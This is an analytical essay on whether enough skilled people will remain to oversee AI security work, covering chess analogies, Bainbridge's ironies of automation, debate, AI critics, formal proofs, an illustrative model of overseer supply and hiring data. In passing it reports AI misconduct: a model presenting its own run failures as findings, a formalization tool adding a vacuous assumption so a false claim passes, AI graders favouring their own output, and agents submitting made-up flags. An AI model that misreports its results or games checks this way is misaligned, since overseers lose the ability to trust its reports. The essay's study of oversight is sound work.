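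Chess gives some grounds for optimism. Its players kept improving for two decades after machines overtook them, and in the 1980s a machine was a fair substitute for players who lacked a human partner. Unlike a chess engine, an AI agent can explain a mistake in words, adjust a puzzle to suit a learner, or set her more of the same kind. A hacker could adapt the way chess players review their games by attempting an old puzzle alone, keeping notes, and then asking an AI to mark the first step where she went wrong.

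But chess and Go may be unusual. Machines also took over the work of the typesetters and telegraph operators in Ericsson's older studies, and hardly anyone trains for it now. People could keep training in security, as they have in chess, or mostly stop, as they did in telegraphy. Which happens depends largely on why people kept learning chess.

One reason is that tournament rules bar players from using an engine during a game. According to The Star's *A top expert on chess cheating* (2022), players may use engines to train and to do research before a match, but engines have also changed how grandmasters cheat. The ban is imperfect, but it makes a player's ranking depend mainly on what she can do alone, so she has a reason to learn from the engine when she uses it at home.

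Organizers of open online hacking contests can't enforce a ban on AI help, though they could in a supervised room. The bigger difference is that a professional chess player's job is the tournament itself, played without an engine, while an overseer will have AI at work and would be foolish to refuse its help. Her employer may not find out how well she works without it until the AI misses something.

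Chess and Go professionals also have fans who know that engines play better but still want to watch people play. Shin earned 250 million won (about US$170,000) and a luxury car for beating KataGo with a two-stone head start. By contrast, first prize at the BSidesSF hacking contest was $1,500. A company that pays for a security test wants its flaws found and has little reason to prefer a slower, weaker human tester.

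Some hackers will keep playing for fun, as most chess players do. Hobbyists sustain a game, but too few of them may put in the thousands of hours of practice that oversight seems to need. Paid demand for human overseers would have to come from something other than an audience, such as a law or company policy that requires a competent person to approve a release.

The rules of chess and Go are fixed, so a pattern that a chess player learns at ten still works when she is forty, and a database of old games stays useful. Only some security knowledge lasts this well. The attack on a repeating XOR key will always work, and so will most of the reasoning behind it. But software, defenses and tools keep changing, and the AI systems that overseers check change within months. Someone who has learned how one model tends to cheat may have to start again with its successor.

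One advantage of change is that contest organizers can invent something neither people nor models have seen before. The 2026 DEF CON final, for example, used a programming language made of bird emoji.

Chess engines can rate every move within seconds, and their ratings are reliable enough for any human to learn from. In capture-the-flag security contests, the system immediately checks the final flag, but nothing comparable rates each step toward it. A language model can comment on every step, but some of its comments will be wrong, and beginners are least able to tell which. When deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release, even the best experts have no known correct answer to check their judgment against.

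Unlike chess players, who learn from an engine and then compete against people, an overseer would have to check AI after learning from it, possibly the same model. If that model regularly overlooks a certain kind of flaw, training with it won't teach her to look for that flaw, and she may then approve work that contains it. She could train with another company's model, but that helps only if the two models don't overlook the same things.

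## How much skill does checking AI work take, and can AI do the checking itself?

It takes little skill to check an answer that a machine can mark right or wrong, but much more to judge how serious a flaw is, whether a system has other flaws, or whether a test measured what its designers meant it to. AI tools can already do a lot of checking, some of it on a scale no human team could match. But someone with expertise still has to decide what the tools should check for.

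### Answers a machine can check

A contest's system can check a flag because it only has to compare two pieces of text. A formal proof lets a machine check far bigger claims. Someone writes the claim in a precise language, then spells out every step of the argument for it. A small program called a proof checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before it. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone else understands it.

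Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a proof of the theorem that a computer can check. The proof has 13 million lines, but nobody needs to read most of them. A mathematician has to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's theorem (no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

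A security finding can seldom be confirmed by checking a single line. Suppose a tester finds that anyone can open a page of company records without logging in. She can prove that the page opens, but this is a flaw only if the company meant to keep the page private. Include Security lists reports of intentionally public pages as a common kind of false alarm. How serious a real flaw is also depends on facts outside the software, such as what the records contain and who would want them.

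Deciding that a system has no more flaws is even harder. A reviewer can confirm a flaw with one working attack but can't rule out further flaws even after a hundred attacks fail, so they have to judge how well the search covered the places where flaws usually are.

Interpreting tests of AI systems also takes judgment, because a correct number can be given the wrong explanation. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the summary would have underestimated the models.

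Published tests can be faulty too. In October 2026 Epoch announced reviews of eight AI benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and the other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight is too few to show how common flaws are across the field.

### A thousand reported flaws

An invented example shows how much a reviewer's skill can matter. A company receives 1,000 reports of flaws in its software, of which 100 are real. An expert accepts 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones. A novice accepts 70% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones.

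| Reviewer | Real reports accepted | False reports accepted | Share of accepted reports that are real | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| Novice | 70 | 270 | 21% | 30 |

Developers who act on the novice's decisions will spend nearly four-fifths of their effort on flaws that don't exist, though she may look fairly competent because she finds most of the real ones. The error rate on false reports matters most because there are nine false reports for every real one.

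Even the expert does worse when real flaws are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports described real flaws, she would accept 9 of them along with about 50 false ones, so only 15% of the reports she accepted would be real. AI tools that produce many plausible but false reports could therefore make an expert's decisions less reliable even if her skill stayed the same.

AI can also help with the checking. Suppose a tool tries to reproduce every report in the original pile and removes 90% of the false ones without losing a real one. The novice now sees 100 real reports and 90 false ones. If her error rates stay the same, she accepts 70 real and 27 false reports, so 72% of what she accepts is real. That is a higher share than the expert achieved without the tool, though the novice still misses 30 real flaws.

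Her error rates would probably change, because the remaining false reports are the ones convincing enough to get past the tool. If she accepted 60% of those, the share of accepted reports that are real would drop to 56%. And if the tool discarded reports of some real flaws, she would never know about those flaws.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that automation needs skilled people comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching for rare failures and taking over when one happens.

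An operator who only watches an automated plant gets out of practice. But she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day. Lectures can't replace the lost practice, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

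Overseers could face the same problem. Most people who now check AI agents learned security before agents could do it for them, so their competence is poor evidence that people who learn by watching agents will be equally good.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

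Bainbridge's most serious objection concerns decisions that a company has given to a computer because people make them badly. An operator can't check these decisions as they happen, because the computer works faster and considers more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, using the same human judgment that the company found inadequate. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A grandmaster has much the same trouble checking a chess engine rated 700 points higher.

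Bainbridge suggests making the computer use decision methods that the operator can follow, at a speed the operator can keep up with, even when this is less efficient. An AI company could do the same by making an agent work in short steps that a reviewer can inspect. The company would have to accept slower work, which its competitors might be unwilling to do.

Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to a person who approves an agent's actions one by one as it works than to a team that reviews a model before release. A plant operator may have only seconds or minutes to act, while a review team can take weeks, rerun tests and ask for help. The company can also delay a release it isn't sure about, at some cost in sales, much as Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

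There is also less evidence for the loss of mental skills than for the loss of physical ones. The study of Polish colonoscopies suggests that experts may get worse at spotting things once AI does it for them, but hardly anyone has measured this in other jobs. Still, however fast skills fade, the automated systems that fail least often may need the most investment in training, as Bainbridge concluded, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

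### The case for AI checkers

Supporters of AI-assisted checking reply that an overseer doesn't have to be as good as the AI, because confirming an answer is often much easier than finding one. A beginner who could never have found the key to the one-byte XOR puzzle can still check it by combining the first encrypted byte, 5A, with the proposed key, 2A, and seeing whether the result is the letter "p". Similarly, an AI critic can point to the line of a program that contains a suspected error, and a person who might never have found that line can test it.

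Debate extends this idea to answers too long for anyone to check in full. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Suppose one model gives a total for a million receipts, and a second model says the total is wrong. The first has to give subtotals for two halves of the receipts. The second points to the half it disputes, and the first splits that half again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, and the judge has only had to check 20 simple additions and read the number on that receipt.

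The judge can't be misled about the total as long as the second model finds the error and reports it. If the total is wrong and the two subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must also be wrong. But this method depends on the question breaking into parts that each have a definite answer. "Is this system safe enough to release?" doesn't divide as cleanly, and two models trained in similar ways may both miss the same problem.

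Experiments with human judges have given debate some support. In 2024 Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about a story they hadn't read, while two models that had read it argued for different answers and quoted from the text. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. But these judges lacked only information, since they would have understood the story if they had read it. An overseer who can't follow a memory-corruption attack won't get nearly as much help from quoted code.

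Work on AI critics is closer to security. In another 2024 experiment, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. People working with this critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. In the example of the 1,000 reports, they would accept fewer of the 900 false ones, and a reviewer's skill matters most in rejecting those. These reviewers could already read code, so the experiment can't show how well someone without that skill would do.

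Formal proofs are the strongest support for AI-assisted checking, because the final check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that human reviewers can read only a limited amount of code, while AI keeps writing more. The company proposes that people define once what "correct" means for a whole type of task, then let software apply that definition to every new case. The human work then stays the same however many programs the AI writes. In a project to translate between two proof languages, from Rocq to Lean, the company reports a 350-fold speedup over verification by hand.

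### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem published the largest demonstration so far of this approach on ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify just seL4, the core of an operating system.

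Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. The researchers' software turned each test into a formal claim that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash, which Claude then had to prove.

Claude's proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. No team of reviewers could read all this, but they don't have to, because Rocq checks the proofs automatically. While trying to write the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat,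 a widely used library for reading data files.

The researchers proved their claims about compiled programs rather than the source code that programmers write. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this a good choice because compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, have many bugs. A proof about the compiled program holds even if the compiler made a mistake.

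The guarantee is still narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers 239 ways into the libraries and assumes a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and phones use other chips. The guarantee also rules out only crashes, so a library can meet it and still give wrong answers or reveal a password.

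This project is good evidence for Theorem's argument about scale, because one requirement, "never crash", applies to nearly every program. Most of what an overseer has to decide about an AI system is harder to state as a formal requirement. For example, nobody has a formal definition of "this agent won't cheat on its task" that could be used in a proof checker.

### Is it the property someone wanted?

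A proof checker confirms that a program has the stated property, but it can't tell whether that property is the one somebody wanted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give a simple example:

```
What the user wants:   the largest number in the list
Property to prove:     the result is at least 0
Program:               always return 0
```

For the list 5, 3, 7 the program returns 0 instead of 7. The checker accepts this because the property requires only that the result be at least 0. A person who reads the property and thinks about it for a moment will see that it is too weak, but the word "verified" alone won't reveal that.

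Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written proofs are tied to a stated requirement. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for three sets of simple coding tasks, using another team's published method. On one set, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of those accepted had a proof that referred to a requirement defined separately from the program, and 94.7% had no stated result to prove.

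The published method never asked for such requirements, so these numbers don't mean that Claude failed at its task. A few of the programs also stated a useful result without referring to a separate definition. But a manager who read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% correct" would be badly misled. The researchers' own system accepts a proof only if it refers to a separate requirement, and between 11% and 15% of the programs it accepted still failed hidden tests.

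Some faulty statements are much harder to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to formalize an incorrect claim from school algebra, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The tool should have produced a false, unprovable formal claim. Instead, it added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal claim can be proved even though 51 is wrong.

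No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim now has a valid proof. To catch this, a reviewer must notice the added condition and know why it matters. Every specially trained translation tool tested in the study that found this example made the same kind of error, and the tools that were best at translating correct statements made it most often.

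Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing how hard it is to write good specifications, the statements of what a program must do. But they cite a test in which models had to describe how real systems behave. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on grammar but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When one team asked Claude to describe a program called Etcd, it produced essentially a textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself.

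A good specification makes a big difference to the part of a program it covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes took a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct, removed every sign that the code was verified, and had Claude attack it over a weekend. More than 105 million test runs found no memory faults in the program's own code.

They did find two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assume is correct. The other was in the part that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory.

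Someone who had attacked file formats before would probably have asked about that part first, because putting a false size in a file's header is an old attack. Such experience helps an overseer decide what to prove. Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which software somebody has verified. Doing so would at least show a less expert reader where to start asking questions.

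Proofs therefore reduce the number of people who have to read code, but not the skill needed to set the requirements. A company might replace a large team of reviewers with a few people who can read a formal statement and see what it leaves out, and losing one of them would then matter more.

### When AI grades AI

A company could ask another AI to review the requirements, which is useful but doesn't catch every mistake. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications written by AI. That is a high rate for a final check, since a faulty specification can make the whole proof worthless.

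AI graders can also be biased. In Epoch's second round of workplace tests, published in November 2026, models preferred their own output to better work by people, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* If the same model writes and reviews a piece of work, this bias will tend to hide the work's faults.

The same tests show that human graders are still useful because they can catch differences that benchmark scores miss. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

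Epoch wrote these tasks and set the standard, so people at another organization might grade the same work differently. Its results also show AI catching up. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the first round, Hong and colleagues dropped a task on making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgment, which is most of what remains for an overseer.

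It may help to ask an AI reviewer for something a machine can check, such as a formal proof, instead of its opinion. Category Labs develops software for the Monad blockchain. Leading models often missed bugs when they only reviewed its code, but found them when they had to write formal proofs about it, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). A model that writes a proof has to deal with every case, and it gets stuck where the code is wrong. This is one company's experience with its own software, and the company didn't run a controlled comparison.

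People would still have to write the statement to be proved. In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, one such statement is that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fee when it runs. In July 2025, proving this for a model of the system took four person-weeks by hand, and the company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that work. Choosing the statement depended on people who understood how the network could lose money.

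### Must an overseer be able to solve what she checks?

An overseer can confirm a solution that comes with its own evidence even if she couldn't have solved the problem herself. She can run an attack that an AI has found and see whether it works, just as a chess player can follow a forced checkmate she would never have found. She needs more skill when nobody has told her where to look. For example, she can notice that an agent skipped a step only if she knows the step belonged there.

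Few researchers have measured skill at solving problems and skill at checking solutions in the same people. Marzieh Ahmadzadeh, Dave Elliman and Colin Higgins did so with computing students in 2005. Most of the students who were good at debugging were also good programmers, but fewer than half of the good programmers were good at debugging. This suggests that skill at solving problems helps a reviewer but isn't enough. The students were beginners fixing small programs, so the proportions may differ among professionals.

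In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who programmed without AI had their biggest advantage in finding errors, which suggests that people learn to review partly by solving problems themselves. Someone who goes straight to reviewing AI's work would miss that practice.

In the university CTF that Tang and colleagues studied, players who knew more about security wrote better instructions for the AI assistant and got better results. Their trust in its answers also fell more than other players' did as the contest went on, mainly because they had seen it reason badly or invent things. Doubting wrong answers is a large part of an overseer's job, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether these players doubted only the wrong ones.

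Contest experience seems to have mattered less than knowledge. Eight of the ten highest-scoring people in the study had attended two contests or fewer, and four of those eight were at their first. Seven of the eight rated their knowledge of the subject as at least intermediate. They had evidently learned security outside contests, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to train overseers without them. But the study included only 41 people, and they had AI to help them.

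The same contest gives reason to doubt that adding a person always improves the result. The researchers also ran AI agents on the puzzles without human help, and the best agent would have finished second among all the teams, at a cost of $96.32. Human players often held the AI back by giving it poor instructions or leaving out details it needed. A company that puts an unskilled person in charge of a capable agent may get worse work and no real oversight.

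Solving puzzles and checking an agent's work are different tasks, and an agent that ranks second in a contest can still submit a made-up flag. An overseer probably needs enough skill to follow a worked attack, change a detail and predict what will happen. She doesn't have to be faster than the agent or able to find every attack it finds. She also needs practice at reviewing, perhaps on work in which a trainer has planted known errors, since many good solvers are poor at finding other people's mistakes.

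## How soon would a break in training leave too few overseers?

If beginners stopped becoming experts today, the number of overseers probably wouldn't fall for several years, because people already in training would keep qualifying. A shortage could come much sooner if trained people leave or if companies suddenly need many more of them. The evidence on whether fewer people are entering the field is mixed, and none of it covers AI overseers directly.

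### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose 1,000 people are skilled enough to oversee AI hacking tests, and 5% of them leave each year to retire or change careers. Replacing those 50 people each year keeps the total at 1,000.

Now suppose the contests stop training people properly and only 20 new experts arrive each year. The total falls toward 400, where the 5% who leave are also 20 people. The formula is:

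```
S(t) = 400 + 600e^(-t/20)
```

S is the number of experts, and t is the number of years since arrivals fell to 20. After ten years, e^(-10/20) is about 0.607, so S is 400 + 364 = 764.

Training time also delays the decline. If training takes eight years, people who started before the break keep qualifying until year 8, so the problem doesn't appear in a head count until then. The total falls to 764 in year 18. If the break came in 2026, the decline would start in 2034 and the total would reach 764 in 2044.

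The same delay slows any recovery. Suppose employers notice the problem once a tenth of the experts have left, between years 11 and 12, and immediately bring the number of beginners back to normal. Those beginners need eight years to qualify, and by then only 735 experts remain. With 50 new experts a year from then on, it takes about 19 more years to get back to 900.

The result depends heavily on how many experts leave each year. In this table, only that rate changes, from 5% to 10%, starting in year 0.

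| Year | Experts if 5% leave each year | Experts if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 725 |
| 13 | 867 | 518 |
| 18 | 764 | 393 |
| 28 | 621 | 271 |
| Long run | 400 | 200 |

If experts leave at a rate of 10%, more than a quarter of them are gone before the break in training has any effect. For the next few years, the reasons experts leave therefore matter more than the number of beginners who start.

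A head count could also hide the decline after year 8. Employers might fill the 30 missing places each year with people who have the right job title but can't do the work without AI. The payroll would still show 1,000 overseers in year 18, but only about 764 of them would be competent. Only testing them without AI would reveal the difference.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Nobody appears to count how many people start training to oversee AI, so evidence on entry has to come from related jobs. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from the US company ADP. The researchers first reported in August 2025 that young people were losing ground in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The latest version follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026.

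Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they laid more off. This should worry anyone who depends on a supply of future experts. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

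Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but part of the rise to 19% came from a change of method. The gap was already 15% in July 2025 by the current measure.

It is much less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say themselves that their figures are descriptive, and they report several reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. In a comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, adjusting for education cuts the gap for young workers from 18 percentage points to 9.
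- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. The boom had unwound by late 2022, though, and the gap kept growing for more than three years afterward.
- A national survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, while the payroll data show 13.2 points for a comparable period.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) also found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce this in the payroll data.

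Even taken at face value, a 19% shortfall is far milder than the break in the model. If the number of new experts fell by 19%, from 50 a year to about 40, the total in year 18 would be about 925, compared with 764 after the model's break. Security employers might notice only slightly slower hiring.

### Junior security jobs

Figures on security hiring are mixed. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), written for an industry group that Cisco leads, compares job ads in the G7 countries from October 2025 to March 2026 with those from a year earlier. Ads with senior titles grew by 65%, ads with junior titles by 5.9%, and all security ads by 9.5%.

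This is weak evidence that the market has turned against beginners, because only 0.7% of the ads had a junior title and 6.7% a senior one. The other 92.6% had neither, and many beginners presumably start in those jobs. The 5.9% growth in junior ads was also an improvement on the previous six months, when they had shrunk slightly.

In the United States, by contrast, the recruitment company CyberSN found that job ads fell by 26.4% through September 2026, according to *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026). *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports a particularly large drop in leadership posts, which is hard to reconcile with a boom in senior titles. The two sets of figures cover different countries and months, so both could be right if the American market declined after March.

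Job ads are an unreliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more ads for jobs they are less intent on filling.

ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Over half (56%) thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level posts over the past year, while 12% thought it had increased the need. But 53% believed AI was creating new kinds of entry-level work. They split almost evenly on whether AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace; 37% said it had and 36% said it hadn't.

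These are opinions about hiring, not counts of people hired. The same survey is more informative about what the jobs now involve. Almost two-thirds of respondents spent more time checking AI output than a year earlier, and 24% said their employers often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it. Someone who starts in such a job may approve a lot of AI output without getting much practice at judging it.

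Experienced people may be at risk too. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Barracuda on employers cutting roles while seeking people who can check AI tools. If employers lay off experienced testers who then leave the profession, the model's 10% column becomes more realistic. A vendor's report is weak evidence for that, and the payroll study found no such gap among experienced workers in general.

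### Why curl stopped paying for bugs

Bug bounties, which are payments for reported flaws, give learners another way to enter the field. They can work on real software without being hired first. Someone who knows the code also judges their reports, which is feedback a contest's scoring system can't provide.

That judgment takes an expert's time, and AI has made that time easy to waste. curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. It had been getting a lot of bad reports, many of them written by AI, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saying that the project had to "brake the flood in order not to drown".

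Stenberg had tried milder measures. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good reports that people made with AI's help and that led to fixes in curl. But curl's few maintainers had to read every report to find the good ones, much like the reviewer in the earlier example who faces nine false reports for every real one.

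curl is a single project, so its decision can't show that bounties are disappearing. It does show how a shortage of reviewers can arrive without any break in training. The number of people who could judge a curl report didn't have to fall. The number of reports only had to grow faster than they could read, and the project then closed a route by which new reviewers might have learned.

### Mathematicians who may leave

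Mathematics is an early example of how trainees react when AI takes over the work they are training for. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026. Of these, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months.

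The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more inclined to answer. The question also asked only whether the chance had fallen, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who had decided to quit. But almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI solutions to open problems, so a later survey might have found more pessimism.

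These people are years into their training, which matters for the supply of overseers because the model's eight-year delay assumes that everyone who has started will finish. If six in ten people at every stage of training quit at once, arrivals would immediately fall from 50 to 20, and the total would reach 764 in year 10 instead of year 18. Hackers halfway through their training could also quit, especially if they had been practicing mainly for the rankings.

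Some of the mathematicians described how AI could make it harder to enter the field. One worried that a university would prefer AI credits to a postdoc costing 20 times as much. Another wrote a first paper by doing simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed, and found a mentor in the process. AI could now do those calculations, but this mathematician still wants supervisors to give such projects to students.

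Others were less sure that demand would fall. One thought it equally plausible that the field would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI. Another was considering a move into AI safety. Mathematicians who leave the field could therefore become overseers, and people who can already follow a hard proof might need less than eight years of further training.

### Six companies need auditors

Demand for overseers may rise well before the supply falls. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each set up a safety-monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor before the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January.

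Four weeks is too short to train anybody, so the first auditors will have to be people who already have the skills. Many of them probably work for other AI companies, security firms or government institutes. If each of the six audits needed 20 people who could judge hacking tests, the total would be 120, which is more new experts than the model adds in two years.

The real number could be much smaller. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitments Stan lists also set no standard for auditors' skill. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that checks whether documents exist, which would require few people who understand an exploit.

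If demand for experts grew by even 5% a year, meeting it in the model would take 50 new people to replace those who leave and another 50 for the growth. The number of people qualifying would have to double just as the contests became less useful for training them.

### Could demand fix the supply?

An economist might expect a shortage to correct itself, because scarce skills pay more and better pay attracts people. There is some evidence of this in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, which reports that US security ads asking for AI skills offered a median salary 14.9% above the median for all security ads. Regulation also seems to be adding to demand. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that the share of organizations saying regulation affects their hiring rose from 40% to 95%. SANS sells security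 training, so it benefits if employers believe their staff need more.

Higher pay works fastest on people who are already trained. It can bring back those who left and persuade others to stay. In the model, 20 new experts a year would keep the total at 1,000 if only 2% left each year. But that implies an average career of 50 years, so keeping people longer can solve only part of the problem.

Higher pay would be slow to turn beginners into experts, because they would still need eight years of training. They would also risk finding that the jobs no longer exist when they finish, and the mathematicians' answers suggest that many young people don't want to take that risk.

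If people train mainly because employers demand experts, governments have less reason to pay for large training programs now and more reason to make sure that companies pay for competence. An audit rule that required the people signing to show what they can do without AI would give beginners something to aim for. If the rule required only a signature, it would create jobs but give people little reason to learn.

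### Could AI shorten the training?

AI tutors might turn beginners into experts in less than eight years. Experiments on AI and learning offer some hope of this, but most were short and none trained a security expert.

Faster training would help mainly by making mistakes quicker to repair. If training took four years instead of eight, the decline would start earlier, in year 4, because fewer people would be in training when the break came. But if employers again responded once a tenth of the experts were gone, the number of experts would fall to a low of 809 instead of 735.

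People who believe in AI tuition can reasonably be more relaxed about waiting, but only after someone has shown that it works. In the model, the decline begins in 2034, so extra beginners would have to start a four-year course by 2030 to prevent it. A trial that follows beginners for four years and tests them without AI would have to start almost at once to give an answer in time.

### What if AI outgrows human checking first?

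The strongest reason to doubt that a shortage will matter is how fast AI is improving. In 2026 alone, AI beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time and then beat its hardest one. In the model, the first experts lost to a break in training would not be missed until 2034. By then AI may do most of the checking that people do now, or its work may be too difficult for even a very skilled person to judge.

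Much of this seems likely, and it weakens the case for an expensive program to produce experts in the 2030s but strengthens the case for supporting the experts who already exist. Over the next few years, people will have to decide which checks to hand over to AI and find out whether the AI checkers miss things. Only today's experts and trainees who are nearly finished can do this in time, so keeping them in the field and their skills in practice should come before recruiting beginners.

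More training wouldn't help much if people could no longer check AI's work at all, even with AI's help. A company would then have to rely on formal proofs where it had them and otherwise limit what its systems could do.

Nobody knows whether human checking will still be needed in 2034. Even someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be obsolete by then accepts a 30% chance that it won't be. If training takes eight years, the experts needed in that case have to start training now.

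## Which contest formats still train and measure people?

Contests still measure people's skill fairly well when the players sit in one room and the rules ban AI. Formats that allow AI can also distinguish stronger teams from weaker ones, but the rankings reflect each team's agents, software and budget as well as its members' skill. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the new formats makes players better at security.

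The ratings below are judgments based mostly on organizers' own accounts. They cover the five things a contest supplies and what each format costs.

| Format | Practice | Feedback | Ranking | Selection | Company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site, AI banned | Good | Right or wrong only | Good | Good | Good | Venue, travel, few places |
| Live solving on a shared screen | Good for a few | Others can see mistakes | Good, but favors speed | Good | Some | Few players at a time |
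| Separate AI and no-AI rankings | Good without AI | Right or wrong only | Depends on honesty | Weak online | Good on site | Policing |
| Classroom contest | Good | Good with a skilled teacher | Local only | Weak | Good | Teachers' time |
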